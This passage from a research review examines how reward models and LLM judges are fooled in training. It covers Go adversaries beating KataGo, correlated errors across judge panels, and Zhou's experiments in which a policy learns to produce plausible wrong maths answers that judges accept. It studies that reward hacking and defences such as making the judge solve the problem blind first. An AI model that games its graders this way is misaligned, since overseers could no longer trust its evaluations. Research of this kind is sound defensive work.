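A policy can benefit even though a determined attacker still nearly always succeeds, because the policy searches much less thoroughly. It wrote four answers to each prompt, and the whole training run scored roughly 330,000 answers, only about two and a half times as many as the attack could try on a single rejected answer. The attack also keeps every edit that helps with one particular answer, however strange the result looks. A policy has to find habits that earn reward on many prompts, and the drift penalty discourages it from writing anything very unlikely under its starting model. If an error moves from 49 edits away to 83, an attacker with 512 steps will still reach it, but a policy may no longer find it.

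This matches Lyu and colleagues' idea of exposure, in which an error matters in training only if the policy writes it often enough to be rewarded for it. Pushing errors further away can reduce their exposure without removing them. The protection could weaken as policies train longer or explore more widely, and it would help little against someone who deliberately searches for answers the grader misjudges.

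Policy training can also expose errors that text edits miss. When Beigi and colleagues trained a policy with Adv-RM's reward, it gamed just over a third fewer coding tasks than a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. Adv-RM's adversary hadn't specifically searched for ways to game coding tests, so some robustness seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar error, but most of the gaming remained.

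### The earlier experience with Go

Researchers had already tested adversarial training on programs that play the board game Go. The rules determine who wins, so the labels are always right, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, by getting it to misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs could defeat this adversary.

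KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where this attack was under way. KataGo gradually learned to beat the adversary. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the adversary started winning again after further training against the updated program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had far more of this training. These versions never lost to the original adversary. But after further training with 8% of the compute used for the defence, a version of that adversary won up to 92% of games with a slight variation on the same attack. KataGo also lost to a new attack, in which it needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games even when KataGo examined 512 positions before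 each move, far more than it needs to play better than people.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it remained vulnerable. A retrained adversary using the ring attack beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and in 27% when it examined 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version even at 65,536 positions per move.

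In another experiment, KataGo went through nine rounds of adversarial training, playing 18% of its training games against the latest adversary. The final program beat all nine adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary trained to attack it won 42% of their games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. All the adversaries exploited ring-shaped groups, varying the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. These changes hardly matter to a human player but were enough to beat the program.

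Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary, starting from an early version of the original adversary and not letting it learn from the intermediate rounds. Its training took less than 5% of the compute needed for the defended program, yet it won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions, its win rate fell to 4%. The nine rounds had made KataGo robust to old attacks and harder for a new adversary to beat, but had not removed the underlying weakness.

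The labels were perfect, so wrong labels can't explain the failure. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that if finding them took less compute, it could be possible to train on enough attacks to cover the rest. For graders, the closest parallel is a developer who stops training once the adversary's usual attack fails. Go is a harsher test than ordinary policy training, though, because a Go adversary can play any legal move and has no drift penalty, and nobody stops it when its play becomes strange.

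A later experiment with chat models was more encouraging. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model alongside an attacker that tried to make it produce harmful answers, then ran three established attack methods directly on the finished model. The model resisted them much better than the comparison models did, especially the two attacks that write readable prompts. The training had also focused mainly on readable attacks, so this looks like the pattern in Tamber and colleagues' results, where robustness carried over best between attacks that produce similar text. But the attacks ran with their default settings, and a larger search might have reduced the advantage.

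## Errors that the grader, the adversary and other models share

A shop takes 25% off an £80 jacket and then another 10% off the reduced price. The correct price is £54, but a model that adds the two percentages gets £52. Suppose the grader makes this mistake, and so does every other model the developer can use. A search for answers on which graders disagree, like Adv-RM's, will miss £52 because they all accept it. An adversary rewarded only when the grader accepts its answer may well write £52, but a second model will label it correct. The second model will also label £54 wrong, so retraining the grader on these labels would reinforce the mistake.

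The method's first two premises are that search can find the errors that matter and that some label source can recognise them. Both premises are weakest when all the available models make the same errors.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to the multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer will accept the same answer from another model. Kim and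 colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Agreement on a "wrong" answer sometimes means that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions, out of about 12,000, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong option. In six of the seven, the question or its key was flawed. But such cases were too rare to account for a rate of 60%.

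Better judges still seem to share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge picked the right answer in 91% to 93% of pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. If two judges each get 8% of pairs wrong, independent errors would coincide on 0.64% of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, errors would coincide on about 5% of pairs, so each judge would share roughly 60% of its errors with the other.

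A standard formula converts the average correlation r between n judges into an effective number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For these three judges it gives 1.4 effective votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) got 2.2 for nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On about half of those items, the judges saw a contradiction and most of the 100 human annotators did not. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

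Sampling one model repeatedly may not expose a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, each tended to give it consistently across samples. In the comparison the paper reports in most detail, the models shared only 12 wrong answers, too few for a firm conclusion.

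Weaker judges can make a panel's errors more independent without making its verdicts more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges were right only 66% of the time, and a judge can be independent simply because it makes many mistakes of its own. The mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

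*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) gives better grounds for using a different model as the judge. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, filtering a model's answers with a judge from another family generally improved accuracy more than letting the model judge its own answers. The benefit was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. However, the study did not train the answering models to satisfy the judge.

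### What happens when a policy trains against its own judgement

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as both policy and judge. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths questions, then judged them without a reference answer. Each training pair consisted of an answer the judge accepted, marked as preferred, and one it rejected. Zhou trained the policy on these pairs, then ran a second iteration. Zhou compared the policy's answers with the known solutions throughout, but did not use the results in the judge's prompts or in training.

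The policy had to answer in a short structured format with its extended reasoning switched off. This limited its accuracy to about 21%, so it made many errors that the judge could miss.

The difference between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy follows from the two kinds of mistake a judge can make. It accepts right answers at a rate of 1 minus its false-negative rate (the share of right answers it rejects), and it accepts wrong ones at its false-positive rate. Its overall pass rate is therefore

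pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting the accuracy from both sides gives

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, the accuracy was 0.209, the judge's false-positive rate was 0.651 and its false-negative rate was about 0.036. Wrong answers that the judge passed therefore made up 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.515 of all answers, and right answers that it failed made up 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.008. The difference, 0.507, is how far the pass rate exceeded the accuracy, so the judge was already passing 0.716 of answers when only 0.209 were right.

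After two iterations, the average pass rate over three runs was 0.938 and the accuracy was 0.202. The policy had become much better at satisfying the judge but no better at arithmetic. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed and accuracy rose by about three points, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the gap to widen. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were neatly set out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than before, so a bias toward long answers doesn't explain the result.

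The gap can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, since no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. At any one moment this is true by arithmetic, although Zhou calls it a falsifiable bound. It becomes falsifiable only when the starting accuracy sets the ceiling, which assumes that training doesn't change accuracy. That assumption held here, with a ceiling of 0.791 and a final gap of 0.735.

The ceiling also explains why the gap was much smaller when the policy could reason at length. On a variant of the maths test, the policy's starting accuracy was 84%, the ceiling was 0.164 and the gap after training was 0.086. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A small gap may only mean that the policy makes few mistakes, and it would widen again on harder problems.

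### Asking more judges

Zhou gave the same answers to judges that had played no part in the training. These results come from the run in which the panel did best:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Discrimination after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (also the policy) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 5.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 16.5 points |
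| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.2 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 8.6 points |

After training, the three-family panel accepted 65% of wrong answers, averaged over three runs. Errors found by fooling one model had become more convincing to models from two other companies. Adv-RM's attacks barely transferred between reward models, but Adv-RM rewarded its adversary for making those models disagree, while nothing steered Zhou's policy away from shared errors.

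After training, the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone, and correlation between the judges is only part of the reason. If the three had decided independently, they would have unanimously accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of the wrong answers, not far below the actual 55%. Before training, the same calculation gives 24%, against an actual 44%. So training mostly made each judge easier to fool, and a panel of judges that each accept most wrong answers won't be strict even if they decide independently.

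Putting the panel into the training reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Training against only Llama, which is from another model family, went somewhat better, but the final gap was still large at 0.40, compared with 0.61 when Qwen3-4B judged itself on the same questions.

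Zhou explains the panel's failure with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. The more plausible a wrong answer looks, the more likely each judge is to accept it. Among answers that look equally plausible, the judges' decisions are independent of one another.

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge has a false-positive rate of 50%. Three fully independent judges would all accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but these three do so 36.5% of the time, because they all accept 73% of the plausible ones. If the policy learns to write only plausible errors, all three judges will accept 73% of its wrong answers. The false-positive rate of a majority vote would rise from 50% to 97%.

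The general result holds for any voting rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Under such a rule, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's false-positive rate. When every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is also almost certain to accept it.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that every judge's acceptance rate rises with a single signal, plausibility. If one judge reliably detected arithmetic mistakes, its acceptance rate wouldn't rise with plausibility, and under a unanimity rule its rejection would be enough to block the bad answers. The theorem doesn't rule out such a judge, nor does it show that a policy can always reach answers that every judge accepts.

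Hossain and colleagues provide some evidence that judges don't all respond to the same things. Their panel of ten open-weight judges reached the wrong majority on 319 RewardBench pairs. On 104 of these, removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors made the majority right, so other judges on the panel had preferred the better answer but were outvoted. This is hard to exploit because a developer needs trusted labels to know which cluster to remove. Low correlation between votes isn't a reliable sign of safety. In an artificial test that concentrated errors in one group of judges, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 while the majority became less reliable.

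### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B, acting as the judge, still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to work out the answer itself and reject anything it was unsure about. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before comparing, and counted the candidate answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate answer remained visible throughout.

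That test used 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. A larger test gives stronger evidence. The judge attempted all 1,319 test questions without seeing the policy's answers, which were then accepted if they matched its solutions. This method accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones. The judge could evidently solve most of these problems, but had failed to use that ability when it was shown the policy's answers.

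Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness earlier in *Do Before You Judge*, without any training against the judge. On a broad set of exam questions, even strong models such as Llama 3.1 405B scored only around 60% at grading wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. Giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference made its grading depend much more closely on how well it could answer the questions.

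The method limits false positives in a way that plausibility scoring does not. Suppose the judge reaches its own answer independently of the candidate, and accepts only exact matches. It can accept a wrong answer only by producing the same wrong answer itself, and it can't do that on a question it gets right. Hence

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the accuracy is measured on questions that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling near 7%. The actual rate was lower because two models that both slip on an arithmetic problem usually reach different numbers.

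On other tasks, wrong answers coincide more often. A judge that solves 60% of the questions a policy gets wrong can accept at most 40% of the policy's wrong answers. If the judge's wrong answers match the policy's 60% of the time, as in the first of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, it will accept 24% of them. Training could push this rate higher, because it now rewards the policy for reproducing the judge's mistakes. Zhou acknowledges that the remedy depends on the two models' errors being largely independent. In three two-iteration training runs that based the reward on the judge's blind solutions, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the problems were easy for the judge, and the better reward prevented reward hacking but did not improve the policy's accuracy.

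Requiring a judge to commit to its own solution first may make it worse if it can't do the task. In a coding experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge chose among them. With the same small model as judge, acceptance of the chosen programs exceeded their true pass rate on hidden tests by 59 percentage points. When the judge had to commit to a solution first, the excess rose to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the excess from 38 points to 23. This improvement was much smaller than in mathematics, perhaps because the judge can't simply check whether two programs are identical. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect on their exam questions, where a judge's own answers helped only if it could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. They warn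 that this threshold will differ between tasks.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, show most clearly what a wrong reference does. Financial professionals wrote difficult questions with model answers and graded the responses of several language models. GPT-4o then had to pick the correct response from each pair, on these questions and on a smaller set of maths and reasoning problems. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, depended on whether it could answer the question itself:

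| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

On questions the judge couldn't answer, it graded worse with its own answer as the reference than with no reference, while a correct reference made up most of the loss. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so the reference had to be correct but didn't have to be written by a person.

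Zhou's explanation for the improvement is less certain. It is based on *anchoring*, meaning that the judge's own solution drifts towards the answer it has been shown. But the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation. If it followed that order, it had no room to calculate anything before giving a score. The blind solver in a later set of runs could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the judge room to work through the problem. Telling a judge to recompute the answer doesn't settle this unless it also has enough tokens to do so. The cause matters to developers because extra reasoning on every answer makes a judge more expensive to run.

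### Using the errors as hard negatives

Zhou's study provides unusually good evidence about the two steps that come before retraining a judge. It doesn't test whether adversarial self-generation works, because Zhou never retrained a judge on the policy's errors.

Hard negatives were easy to find. After Zhou's policy had trained on a few hundred questions, its own judge accepted roughly 950 of its wrong answers to the 1,319 test questions. Bukharin and colleagues' over-trained policy was a poor adversary, probably because it so often wrote good answers. Zhou's policy was wrong 80% of the time, so training it to gain the judge's acceptance mostly made its wrong answers more acceptable. With a policy that could reason at length, only around nine answers in 100 would have been hard negatives. The search didn't require any model to recognize that an answer was wrong, so a policy rewarded for acceptance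 can happen to produce errors that it shares with every judge. A search for disagreement would miss these errors.

The search doesn't always succeed. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, two of five runs showed no such inflation. In the other three, the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%.

Labelling the errors is the harder step. Zhou's figures imply about 266 right answers and 1,053 wrong ones on the test set after training. If developers labelled an answer wrong whenever at least one judge in the three-family panel rejected it, they would flag about 472 of the wrong answers and 96 of the right ones. About 17% of the flagged answers would therefore be right. Since 20% of all the answers were right, these labels would be scarcely more accurate than labelling every answer wrong. Using Qwen3-4B's blind solutions instead, they would flag about 1,042 wrong answers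 and 8 right ones, so less than 1% of the flagged answers would be right.

The same model whose verdicts had failed produced those far better labels. Labels therefore have to come from a source that is independent of the judge's opinion of the answer it is grading, but the source can sometimes be the same model. When the model can't solve the problem, though, its blind solution can't provide a reliable label, and the label has to come from somewhere else.

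The bound on blind solving doesn't apply to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, because the judge can get reliable evidence from the answer itself. Someone who can't work out an integral may still be able to differentiate a proposed answer and see whether it gives back the original function. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, which solved 42% of a set of competition integrals, to judge a policy that solved 50%. Training raised the policy's score to 67%.

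The judging prompt can matter even when answers are easy to check. Simonds and colleagues also had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judge its own attempts at an arithmetic puzzle, where checking an answer takes little more than evaluating an expression. The policy learned to exploit three of the four judging prompts. It did not learn to exploit the most explicit one, and with that prompt it improved about as much as a policy trained with a program that checked the answers.

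Zhou's numbers may not hold for the largest current models. Most of the experiments used grade-school mathematics, the judges had at most 14 billion parameters, and the biggest gaps came from a policy that wasn't allowed to reason at length. The effect was weaker when Llama-3.1-8B judged itself, because that judge had accepted only 13% of wrong answers to begin with. But the coding experiment let the policy reason normally and still produced a large gap. The shared errors that Hossain and colleagues measured in GPT, Claude and Grok also suggest that a panel of strong judges would have blind spots that a policy could find, although that study didn't train a policy to look for them.

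It is unclear whether a judge could learn from these hard negatives, even with perfect labels. The errors are arithmetic mistakes in otherwise tidy solutions, so the judge would have to learn to redo the arithmetic. A judge that gives its score immediately may be unable to do that reliably, however many examples it is trained on. One that reasons first might learn to compute its own answer routinely, which would apply Zhou's remedy without a prompt to enforce it. To test this, researchers could retrain both kinds of judge on answers labelled by blind solutions, then run self-play again against each.
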